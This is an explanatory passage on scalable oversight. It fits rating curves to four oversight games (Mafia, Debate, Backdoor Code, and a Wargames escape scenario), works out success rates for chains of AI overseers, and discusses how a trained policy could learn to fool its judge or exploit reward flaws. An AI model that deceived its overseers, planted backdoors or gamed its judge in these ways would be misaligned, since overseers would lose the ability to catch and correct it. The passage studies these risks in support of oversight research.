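These ratings measure skill at one particular game. To relate them to general ability g, for which Engels and colleagues use ratings from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, they assume a line with a flat section at each end:

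$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below g₁ a model is too weak to play the game sensibly, and above g₂ more ability brings no further benefit. Between the two, a model gains α points in the game for each point of general ability. The overseer and its opponent have separate lines, so greater ability may help one role more than the other.

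Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games. In the party game Mafia, the overseers are villagers looking for a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who have seen evidence the judge hasn't. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for planted flaws, and in Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. The last column gives the predicted success rate when the overseen model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

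| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, the escaping AI stays mostly level | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses wins half the time. The rates are also calculated from the fitted lines, using the best number of steps for each game, rather than measured by running a chain of overseers.

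When both lines have a slope of 1, a short formula shows what a chain can achieve. Let D be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. Every step must succeed, so the chain succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{chain}} = \left[\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}}\right]^n$$

More steps make each one easier but add more chances to fail. The two invented cases below have the same chance of success in a single step:

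| Steps | D = 500, a = 200 | D = 1,000, a = 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 58% |
| 3 | 16% | 71% |
| 6 | 8% | 76% |

A chain of overseers helps a lot when overseeing is much easier than evading at equal ability, and very little when that advantage is small. Without any advantage, a single step of oversight is best. The benefit also varied when Burns and colleagues passed labels through models of intermediate size. This improved results on chess puzzles, helped only slightly on language tasks, and made no difference for reward models.

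Training against a judge may break several assumptions of this model. An Elo rating summarizes how a player does against many opponents. Engels and colleagues' evading models also followed a prompt and did not learn from their losses. A policy in training makes thousands of attempts against the same judge and adapts to its particular errors. Its rating against that judge could therefore rise quickly while its general ability hardly changes.

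The chain formula also multiplies the success rates as if the steps were independent. If successive generations of models share errors, as capable models often do, each overseer is likely to miss mistakes that the previous one missed. The formula also assumes that each step either fails completely or succeeds completely and produces an overseer that the developer can trust. But a real policy might learn mostly useful skills along with a few ways to fool its judge, and then become the judge of its successor.

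A high success rate per game may not be enough, because if a judge catches 90% of attempts to deceive it, training still reinforces whatever the other 10% had in common. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization to find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. Their experiments can't confirm this for much stronger judges.
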